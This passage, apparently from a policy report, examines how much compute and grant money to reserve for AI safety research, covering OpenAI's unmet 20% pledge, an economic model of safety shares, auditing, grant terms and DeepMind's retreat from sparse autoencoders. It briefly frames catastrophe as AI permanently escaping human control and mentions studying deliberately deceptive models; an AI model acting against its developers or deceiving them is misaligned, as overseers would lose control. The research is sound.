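Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. They said its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using 20% of the company's compute. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about this.

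One of Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would allocate the 20% over time. OpenAI could have meant either 20% or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI's 2023 compute could do 100 units of work a year, the team would have received 80 units in total under the first reading and 20 under the second.

The team may not have received even the smaller amount. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, the team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. Even if OpenAI's total compute had doubled since the pledge, 2% of it would be only 4% of the 2023 amount. The 1% to 2% figure is second-hand, and the Fortune account relies on unnamed people who may have had grievances. But several of them agree, and OpenAI had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify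 what the team received.

OpenAI's case shows how little a percentage commits a company to when the promise doesn't state a yearly amount and nobody has to report on it. It isn't evidence that safety shares can't work, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have tried one.

### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a mathematical model to calculate how large a safety share should be and when a laboratory should use it. The model follows one laboratory from the point where AI can do all its programming to the point where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the laboratory's compute doubles every six months. The laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator can change this split to reduce the risk of catastrophe, defined here as a permanent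 loss of human control over AI.

The *hazard* is the chance of a catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. Part of it builds up with time, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The rest comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge $S$ that multiplies both parts by $e^{-S}$, so adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves all later hazard. If $H$ is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

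$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

Gan assumes that $P$ is 75% at full speed, which makes $H$ about 1.39.

Two limits stop the regulator from simply giving everything to safety. The *service budget* caps how much customers can lose. Their benefit rises with the square root of the compute they get, so cutting their share from 45% to $i$ throughout the period costs them a fraction

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{i}{0.45}}$$

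of the services they would have received. In the main case the cap is 11.5%, so the regulator can cut customers to 35.2% and raise safety to 14.8%. The other limit is a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the laboratory. The deadline has no effect if all the extra compute comes from customers, since capability research then continues at full speed.

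Gan compared several ways of spending the same service budget, with capability research always at 50%.

| Plan | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One preset switch | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve preset stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Changing the share once improves on a constant share by 5.5 percentage points. A more complicated schedule with ten additional changes adds only 1.1 points more.

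All four are fixed plans in the model, where each level of capability arrives on a known date. A real laboratory would have to measure its models' capabilities to know when to switch, but the decision still wouldn't depend on what its safety research had found.

These probabilities are illustrative. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% figure "for the sake of example" and estimated that a strict safety regime could cut the risk to 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match, which makes the research quite productive. If a pause would cut the risk only to 50%, the constant share leaves a 62.9% risk and the twelve-stage plan leaves 58.1%. If the risk at full speed is 25% and a pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion as before, the two plans leave 16.3% and 13.8%. The twelve-stage plan leaves less risk in both cases, so the ranking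 of the plans is more reliable than the risk levels.

The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of its output.

### Why early safety work does more

In Gan's model, a safety share $s$ adds

$$0.086\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

to safety knowledge each month. The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

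The plan with one switch keeps safety's share of compute at 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint, which takes about 12 months because progress is slow at first. By then, the extra knowledge has cut the hazard to 48% below its full-speed level, and the reduction lasts for the remaining six months. The constant share has cut the hazard by 31% at month 12 and 43% at month 18.

Gan assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of capability growth, which takes only about the last three months, so having the knowledge early matters.

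Customers also lose less when the laboratory reserves compute for safety early. By month 18, the laboratory has eight times as much compute as at the start and much better models. In Gan's index, a given share of compute is then worth about 8.5 times as much to customers.

The weak point in this argument is the model's assumption that safety research stays equally productive over the 18 months, while better AI makes capability research ten times as productive. The AI Futures Project expects smarter AI systems to help with alignment, so it thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process. Gan finds that safety research would have to become more than 3.16 times as productive over the period before the best plan could shift compute from customers towards safety as time passes. Safety research is unlikely to pass that threshold if it barely benefits from better AI, but would pass it easily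 if it benefits about as much as capability research.

Gan also assumes that what researchers learn in the first month protects equally well against the models of the last month. Ord's worry that early research may address the wrong danger is a reason to doubt this. Gan further assumes that learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so researchers learn as much from a 5% share in month 1 as in month 18. If learning grew with the square root of the amount, growth in compute would no longer be a reason to do safety work early, although the rising hazard and improving models still would be.

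### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

The regulator could take the extra compute from capability research instead of from customers. Each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the endpoint by 0.11 months, which gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive. At the constant 14.8% share, a point taken from capability research cuts about 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers.

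But the delay also makes customers wait for better models, and for any compute that becomes available when capability research ends. Gan considers two extreme cases. Under *full redeployment*, all that compute can serve customers at once, so they lose a lot from the delay and it is better to take the extra compute for safety from customers. Under *no redeployment*, none of that compute can serve customers, and the best constant plan leaves them at 45%, cuts capability research to 40.7% and gives safety 14.3%, which lowers the risk to 54.8%.

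If capability research already takes more than about 64% of compute, slowing it is the better way to free up compute for safety in both cases. According to Gan, Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, so extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

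The size of the service budget affects the risk more than the source or the schedule does. Tripling it to 34.5% allows a constant safety share of about 31%, which customers still pay for, and lowers the risk from 57.7% to 40.9%.

### Committing before knowing how safety research works

A laboratory that promises a fixed share of its compute to safety has to choose the share before knowing how productive its safety research will be. To measure the loss from not knowing this, Gan defined 13 possible safety technologies. In some, research is a quarter or half as productive as expected, or becomes three times as productive over the period. In others, safety knowledge protects less well against stronger models, or danger continues after the endpoint. Three of the 13 include *capability spillover*, which means that safety work also advances capability.

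Gan then looked for the constant split with the smallest *minimax regret*. Regret is the extra risk from choosing a split without knowing which technology is real. If a fixed split leaves a 58.7% risk and an informed regulator could have reached 53.2%, the regret is about 5.5 percentage points. For each split $d$, Gan found the largest regret across the technologies $\theta$, then chose the split for which that figure is smallest:

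$$\min_d\;\max_\theta\;\bigl[P_\theta(d) - P_\theta^{*}\bigr].$$

Here $P_\theta(d)$ is the risk under split $d$, and $P_\theta^{*}$ is the lowest risk an informed regulator could reach with a constant split. This method doesn't require anyone to say how likely each technology is, which is useful when nobody knows. Its drawback is that one unlikely technology can determine the choice of split.

With the 11.5% service budget and full redeployment, the chosen split gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. It does as well as an informed choice in all ten technologies without spillover. Without redeployment, the largest regret in those ten is 0.15 percentage points.

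This is weaker evidence for committing early than it may seem, because the regulator in the model has little to learn. Without spillover, the regulator knows from the start which splits the service budget allows. Under full redeployment, the best of these is always the one with the most safety compute, whether or not the research is productive. Learning whether it is productive can't change the decision, so that information has no option value, as with the uninformative pilots in the $60 million example.

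Risk can be high even when regret is small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the chosen split leaves a 96.8% risk of catastrophe, and an informed regulator could not lower that risk with the same budget.

Spillover makes the choice harder. Gan assumes that in those three technologies a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability compute. More safety compute then brings the endpoint forward, so customers lose less than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would use this slack to require more safety research. A regulator who doesn't know whether spillover is present can't, because the fixed split has to stay within the service budget in every technology. The largest regret under full redeployment is therefore 5.9 percentage points. Learning for certain whether spillover is present would eliminate this regret, but learning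 whether safety research is productive would not reduce it.

The model has only one laboratory, so the faster progress counts partly as a benefit to customers. If laboratories were competing, the faster progress could be one way that safety research does harm.

Gan's test doesn't show that fixed plans are better than adaptive ones. It includes no plan that changes course after a noisy result, such as a negative pilot. It also treats safety research as a single activity, so no plan can drop line A in favour of line B. The staged plan's advantage in the $60 million example came entirely from choosing between lines. Gan tried only constant splits, so the test doesn't cover schedules that start with more safety compute either. Those schedules rely more on early knowledge staying useful, so they could have much larger regrets in the technologies where it fades.

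### Measuring capability spillover

Gan's figure of 0.2 is an assumption, and the AI Futures Project assumes the same figure. In its projections, giving 25% of compute to safety speeds up capability as much as giving another 5% to capability research would. Their agreement isn't evidence for the figure, because neither based it on a measurement.

The same spillover matters more when a laboratory does less capability research. At Gan's constant 14.5% safety share, it effectively adds 2.9 percentage points to a capability share of 50%. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, it adds 5 points to a capability share of 5%, which doubles effective capability research.

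Auditors could try to measure spillover by estimating how much capability compute a safety project's findings would save. If a project used 100 units of compute and its findings saved 20, the spillover ratio would be 0.2. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests that auditors estimate what a company would gain by using the findings in its best models and adjust the safety minimum accordingly. Any estimate of the compute saved would be rough, since nobody knows exactly how much the company would have needed without the findings.

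The closest thing to a public measurement is Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the figure was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If, for example, another 4% of research compute had helped both equally, counting it as safety would have raised the figure from 6% to 10%.

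The estimate sorts work by purpose, so it doesn't measure spillover from safety work to capability. It is also too imprecise for enforcing a binding share. Gan notes that it relied on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's rule for mixed work makes its safety share look smaller, but a company with a legal minimum to meet would have a strong incentive to choose a rule that makes its share look larger.

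### Checking a safety share

Outsiders can't determine from publications how much of a laboratory's work is safety research. In the forum discussion *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one commenter points out that leading laboratories rarely publish work that improves their best models. Counting papers would therefore overstate the safety share of any laboratory that publishes its safety research and keeps the rest secret.

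Monitoring chip use can only partly verify that the reserved compute goes to safety. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but training a model to be honest and training it to write better code can look much the same to the provider. Even someone who reads the training code may be unsure, because a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities.

The AI Futures Project proposes checking whether the company has published the work. The company would have to release the results and most of the code from its safety share, but could withhold details like the design of its models. It could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors with full access to the records could approve further exceptions, as long as the company still published any capability progress.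 A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

Requiring a company to publish its safety research can make the research less useful. The company may keep its best code and methods out of experiments whose details it has to release, so the safety work could end up using models unlike the ones that matter. If the work is kept private instead, auditors have to decide what counts as safety research, which brings back the original problem of distinguishing it from other research.

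Either way, someone has to work inside the company. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor figures like its compute allocation. That is more than OpenAI offered in 2023, but the plan is only to report the share of compute that goes to safety, and doesn't commit Anthropic to maintaining one. The voluntary White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent auditors but, as Gan points out, doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

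Even a perfect audit would measure only how much compute went to safety research. A company could meet a 25% minimum and still waste the compute on large, badly designed experiments, or have too few safety researchers to use it well. Starting at 5% limits how much compute can be wasted. The AI Futures Project recommends an initial share low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capability research.

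## Grant terms and review points in practice

A laboratory can reassign its own compute within days, but a funder who pays an outside team can usually change only what the grant agreement allows. The agreement specifies how long the funding lasts, how much of it is guaranteed, and the conditions for receiving more. It should also state who may stop the work and how much notice the researchers would get.

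A grant's terms have to fit together. If a funder can end a five-year grant with a month's notice, the researchers can plan only a month ahead with any confidence.

Notice is easy to leave out because it costs money only when a project ends. In the $60 million example, a one-in-ten chance that the winning team loses people it needs cuts the staged plan's chance of success from 0.544 to 0.489. Suppose promising every team three months' pay after its pilot would prevent that loss and cost an extra $3 million for the two teams that don't continue. The promise would be worth making if a working detector is worth more than about $55 million.

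It is harder to decide how a funder should react to a poor early result, because researchers will choose their projects with that reaction in mind.

### Why exploration needs room for early failure

The economist Gustavo Manso modelled this problem in a 2011 paper. He distinguished exploitation (improving on methods people already understand) from exploration (trying new ones that may well fail).

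Suppose a researcher has funding for one year and hopes for a second. An established method has a 60% chance each year of producing a result worth 1. A new method has a 20% chance of working, and if it works it produces a result worth 2.5 every year. If it fails in the first year, the researcher can return to the established method in the second. Trying the new method first is worth

$$0.2 \times 2.5 + (0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.8 \times 0.6) = 1.48$$

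over the two years, compared with 1.2 for using the established method throughout. But if the funder renews only after a good first year, the new method gives the researcher a 20% chance of renewal and the established method gives 60%. Most researchers would play safe.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) explains that Manso's solution is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. The later reward matters because a researcher with guaranteed money might otherwise coast. Prompt feedback also helps people drop failing ideas sooner. Manso's model implies nearly the opposite for exploitation. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) summarises the advice for that kind of work as short-term pay for performance and strict termination after failure.

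The funder has to promise not to stop funding after a poor result, even though stopping may look better at that point. A funder who stays free to stop will find it hard to persuade researchers to explore. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe nobody will punish them for short-term failure.

The case for a reserve depends on the funder being free to stop a line. The funder can keep that freedom and also promise to pay the researchers for a while after an honest failure, as long as the remaining $45 million can still go to another line. Without such a promise, the team has a reason to choose an easy pilot.

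### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for evidence of this in American biomedicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly pays for specific projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, chooses researchers and lets them change direction.

| Term | HHMI investigator | Standard NIH project grant |
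|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| What it pays for | A person | A project with defined deliverables |
| Early failure | Lenient first review | Renewal is unforgiving |
| Feedback | Detailed, from an expert panel | Varies widely in quality |
| Time to review | Six weeks | At least three months |

When HHMI drops a researcher, it also keeps paying them through a two-year wind-down period, so the laboratory doesn't have to close while they look for other money.

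HHMI was lenient at the first review, ending 15.5% of appointments, compared with 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. Recent achievements clearly improved a researcher's chances of renewal at the second review but not at the first, which is close to what Manso's model recommends.

The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would have been useless. Azoulay and colleagues instead used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields and still depended on outside grants, especially from NIH. They estimated each scientist's probability $p$ of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as earlier highly cited papers, funding and career age. Each prize winner then counted in proportion to

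$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance. The study dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. The preferred estimates compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so lasting differences in talent would largely cancel out.

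By these estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics changed more, and they used newer scientific keywords.

The flops are useful evidence because they are hard to explain by HHMI picking better scientists. But the judges may have recognised people who were about to try something risky anyway, and the comparison with prize winners can't rule this out because the appointments weren't assigned at random.

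HHMI investigators also had generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers. A funder with a fixed sum therefore can't conclude from the study that one large, long-term grant is better than two ordinary ones. The study tested the HHMI package as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of the long term, the freedom to change topic and the feedback.

For AI safety, the timing may matter most. The HHMI group's output pulled ahead only four or five years after appointment, so a funder who expects to need a deception detector within three years would fund the extra failures and could miss most of the successes. HHMI also funded people with strong records, which a new safety team may not have.

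One story in the paper suggests that reviewers can also be wrong about which projects to stop. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers approved the grant but advised him to drop the third, a method of targeting genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it, got good evidence within four years and later shared a Nobel Prize. Capecchi wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had strong data in time. We can't infer much from his story about how often ignoring reviewers succeeds, since Nobel retrospectives leave out people who did so and failed.

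### Active management at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, also funds research that may well fail, but its staff intervene much more. Programme directors choose projects without strictly following outside reviewers' scores, and change milestones, budgets and timelines as the work goes on. They can end a project quickly if it doesn't progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*.

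Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study how staff use these powers. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make this kind of research more productive. Their evidence is suggestive. The staff may have recognised weak projects and cut them, but a team that loses part of its budget may also publish less because of the cut. The comparison also doesn't include similar projects that ARPA-E left alone, so it can't measure what the intervention added.

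ARPA-E's approach does not simply contradict HHMI's, since the National Academies found that ARPA-E combines exploration with exploitation and has a culture that tolerates failure. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that its model suits research with a practical mission on technologies at an early stage of improvement. Active management makes sense for developing a deception detector if the programme director understands the field and the team can run an informative test within months. It makes less sense for theoretical work that might produce nothing anyone could score in its first two years.

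Funders' power to stop research also needs limits, because they stop work for reasons unrelated to results. Boyea, Daly and colleagues report in *What Exactly Does “Rescoping” Mean?* that in April 2026 the Department of Energy told Congress it had reviewed 2,271 projects and intended to keep or modify 1,951. More than 300 earlier terminations stood. The requested changes could include removing references to diversity or cutting work on solar power, neither of which depends on whether the research was succeeding.

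Even a temporary review can disrupt a team's work. The US government's audit office, GAO, interviewed ten teams that ARPA-E had selected and found that an earlier departmental review had created uncertainty, possible delays and staffing problems. Some grantees went to court over cancellations. EFI Foundation's *Modernizing American Energy Innovation* (2025) describes a lawsuit by the city of Saint Paul, Minnesota, and others, who argued that the department had violated due process and free speech. An agreement that lists the permitted grounds for stopping helps a team plan, though it won't prevent every political decision.

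### Why failing projects keep their funding

More often, funders keep supporting work that is plainly failing. Nelson found in the 1950s that industrial laboratories seldom ended a project formally, and managers still described the same habit decades later.

Ralph Gomory, who had run research at IBM, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Learning to Shut Off the Research Spigot* that a project's problems are usually easy to see but hard to face up to. Stopping a project disappoints people the manager works with, while the benefit goes to some other project. Lawrence Linden, a McKinsey consultant, pointed out that everyone involved gains a little when one more project gets money. Good researchers can also nearly always produce interesting data to justify another year.

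Gomory advised against killing a project without having other work for its researchers. This puts Manso's argument into practice, since a manager will find it easier to admit that a line of research has failed if nobody loses a job as a result.

Past spending also makes it harder to decide whether to continue a project, although the decision should depend only on whether the chance of success justifies the money still to be spent. If a detector would be worth $100 million and the main stage costs $45 million, the chance of success must be at least 45% to justify starting that stage. Once $30 million has been spent, a 15% chance is enough to justify spending the rest. It can therefore be right to finish a project whose prospects have worsened, but a manager who is unwilling to abandon a failing project can make the same argument. To tell the two cases apart, the funder can get a fresh estimate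 of the chance of success from someone who didn't approve the original grant.

Tamara Erickson, another consultant in the article, called the usual pattern "creeping decline". Each key result comes in a little below what the team wanted, until an ambitious project has become an ordinary one. Suppose a detector is meant to catch 90% of deception. At each review it reaches only nine-tenths of the current target, and the team makes that result its next target. No single shortfall looks serious, but after five reviews the target has fallen to 53%.

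Unless someone keeps a project's original target and compares the current work with it, the file can contain years of favourable reviews and no sign that the project is now attempting something much smaller. Companies in the article fudged their milestones, and GAO notes that auditors had found the Department of Energy did not consistently manage its demonstration projects against agreed scopes, schedules and budgets.

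### ARIA cancels an £18 million award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, cancelled part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme before work on that part began. The programme aims to let people use AI in critical systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The cancelled part would have developed AI systems that could use the mathematical tools being built in another part of the programme. ARIA had planned to give its entire £18 million budget to a single new non-profit.

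ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set a deadline of 1 October 2025 and a length of 30 to 50 pages. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders, and ideally letters from people who had agreed to join.

Nobody received the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, programme director David Dalrymple said the last four or five leading AI models had each been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the non-profit was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that ARIA would probably have chosen no winner. When he told colleagues this, the chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. The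 chief executive agreed to this on a call.

ARIA announced the change after the deadline but may have decided on it slightly earlier, since Dalrymple recalls considering it "so close to applications closing". Either way, serious applicants had already done most of the work, so they bore much of the loss, especially those without one of the preparation grants. Stopping a year later would have been worse, because the winner would have had staff and perhaps an office lease.

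Dalrymple's reason is sound, but better AI models don't replace everything ARIA had asked for. Paying for something that will soon be available anyway is usually a waste, and Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan of May 2026, cites a model that rewrote a 16,000-line program by itself, work that might have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. But up to 40 of the 50 pages were for questions about governance, security and the non-profit's long-term independence, and faster progress makes those problems more pressing, if anything.

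The rest of the programme also depended on the cancelled line. Under the original schedule, the non-profit would have taken over maintenance of the finished tools in 2027. Ammann moves the £18 million into a larger effort on the tools and lists their maintenance after the programme ends as an open question. A funder that considers only the line it is stopping can easily miss such dependencies.

ARIA treated work in progress more gently. It left the toolbuilders' existing contracts unchanged and let the first round of application projects run to their planned end, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. It dropped a planned second round for physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity instead. In the newer cybersecurity call, funded teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA now warns applicants that it may pause the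 call, close it early or make no awards in a given round, so they can consider that risk when deciding how much time to put into an application.

### Resolution's conditional $52 million

Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, says its 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. About two thirds of the money therefore has no announced conditions. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers.

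Neither announced condition is a research result. The $52 million can change with circumstances, but it is adaptive in the sense used here only if early findings affect how much compute Resolution needs. That could happen if, for example, a promising way of automating theoretical work turned out to need far more compute. The funder can learn from hiring whether the organisation can use more money, but can learn little about whether its approach works.

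This is a reasonable place to start for a new organisation. Resolution wants to hire many excellent researchers quickly, and if it can't, another $52 million would do little good. A large base of funding also helps it recruit, since few people would leave a good job for a place with six months of funding. Manso's model supports giving exploratory work that kind of security, and Resolution says that finding out why alignment is hard would be a useful outcome.

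The risk is that a team hires well but its research goes poorly. Salaries above the non-profit norm make the hiring condition easier to meet, so meeting it is weak evidence that the next $52 million will be well spent. A funder could also require an outside review of the research, designed so that a team could pass by reporting an honest negative result.

These terms have not yet been tested by a change to the grant. If the conditional money didn't arrive, Resolution would suffer most, because Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. It might have to cut planned research or have its leaders spend time raising money. It hopes to attract other funders once it has shown results, and they would judge its work without having approved the original grant.

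The speed of the decision also counts in its favour. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. At the 3% monthly risk in the example, a six-week delay carries a deadline risk of about 4%, compared with 17% for a six-month delay.

### The Alignment Project's small grants

The UK's Alignment Project makes much smaller grants. In February 2026 it announced first-round grants to 60 projects in eight countries, with over £27 million available, and planned to open a second round that summer. The average grant would be about £450,000 if the first round used all £27 million, and lower if some of it was for later rounds.

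With grants this small, the funder doesn't need to stop many projects. Each ends when its money runs out, and the funder can change direction in the next round. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology describes continuing mentoring from government scientists, who may notice problems long before a final report. Manso's model supports this kind of feedback.

A funding round can serve as a review point only if it comes late enough for the funder to have learned from earlier grants. Projects that received grants in February would have had little to report by summer, so in the second round the funder could respond to the applications and to changes in AI, but hardly to the first round's findings.

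The other difficulty is funding the projects that succeed. In the $60 million example, completing a line of research costs nine times as much as its pilot. If the same ratio held here, following up one average project would cost about £4 million, so another £27 million would cover only six of the 60 projects. Unless a larger fund is ready to take over, a good result may lead only to another small grant, and researchers would have to write new applications and keep their teams together between awards.

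### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

The clearest case of research results changing an allocation comes from inside a company, Google DeepMind. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks an AI model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand, which might let them see whether a model was being deceptive. In an earlier progress report, the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

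In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues couldn't directly check whether sparse autoencoders had found the concepts in a language model, because nobody knows the true list. They looked for a practical test instead. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with hard problems later, they should already help with an easier one.

The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that the detectors hadn't seen in training. It compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. The probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse on the new tricks.

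Before accepting this, the researchers tried to improve the method by retraining the autoencoders on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. They also acknowledged that the comparison slightly favoured the probes, because they had used autoencoders to find and remove misleading patterns in the data.

Smith and colleagues changed direction because other groups had also found disappointing results on different tasks. They didn't think their own result was enough to justify the change. If sparse autoencoders started with even odds of being a breakthrough and each independent negative result halved those odds, one result would lower the probability from 50% to 33%, and four would lower it to about 6%.

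The results weren't completely independent, though. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-authored *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lead authors Kantamneni and Engels say their findings became much more negative between an early post and the final paper. They also doubt that the usual measure of progress, how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity, predicts whether the autoencoder will be useful.

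Later evidence has mostly supported the cut. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may differ from that test, but knowing the features let the researchers check recovery directly, which the DeepMind team couldn't do.

The team kept sparse autoencoders as a tool for investigating strange behaviour and said it might return to them if someone made progress on their main flaws. The researchers moved to other work, including studying models deliberately made deceptive. They lost some of the value of their earlier effort but kept their jobs, which probably made it easier to publish a negative result about their own method. A small non-profit with a grant specifically for sparse autoencoders would have had a much stronger reason to keep looking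 for positive results.

### Writing a review point

A funder can use these questions when drafting a grant.

1. What decision will the review make, and who will make it? Name one person who can continue, expand, change or stop the work, and someone to act if that person is away.

2. What can the team honestly know by then? A detector's first review can test whether it is feasible, but not yet whether it is reliable.

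3. Which results would lead to each decision? Write them down before the work starts, and include a comparison with the best simple alternative, as the DeepMind team did. For exploratory work, the first review can ask whether the team tried something informative and reported it accurately, and leave the demand for success until later.

4. Who will run the test that decides the money? Name someone outside the team.

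5. What outside events would reopen the plan? ARIA changed course because AI models improved faster than expected. A funder could agree in advance to reconsider a line if a new model can already do what the line was meant to achieve.

6. On what grounds can the funder stop, and what notice will the team get? List them, and set aside the cost of the notice period so that nobody has to find it when the project fails.

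7. Who else depends on the line? Ask the other teams before stopping it, and decide who will take over any data, code or maintenance.

8. Where will the money go? If the funder has no better use for it, the team will reasonably ask why it should stop. A named alternative also gives someone a reason to press for a decision.

9. How much work will the review take? HHMI asks for five papers and a short proposal, and finishes in six weeks. A small pilot shouldn't need a 50-page application to reach its next stage.

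### Signs that a review is only a formality

The easiest warning sign to check is whether every project passes. If about half the pilots in a programme should fail, the chance that ten in a row would pass an honest review is about one in a thousand. A high pass rate can also mean that the funder chose safe projects or that teams withdrew before the review, so the records need to include withdrawals and cuts.

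A review can also hardly change anything if the next stage has already begun. If the team has signed contracts for the main stage before the pilot results are in, stopping would be very expensive. The review is similarly constrained if the funder has announced the total amount as though the conditional part were certain.

The file may also show that someone changed the targets after the results came in, without keeping a copy of the old ones. Extensions need a similar check. More time is reasonable when a delivery is late, but a third extension to answer the same question suggests that the people involved are avoiding the answer.

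Some reviews measure only activity, such as hires, papers and money spent. A team can do well on all of these while its method fails. The reviewer should be able to name a result that would have stopped the project and show where in the file someone checked for it.
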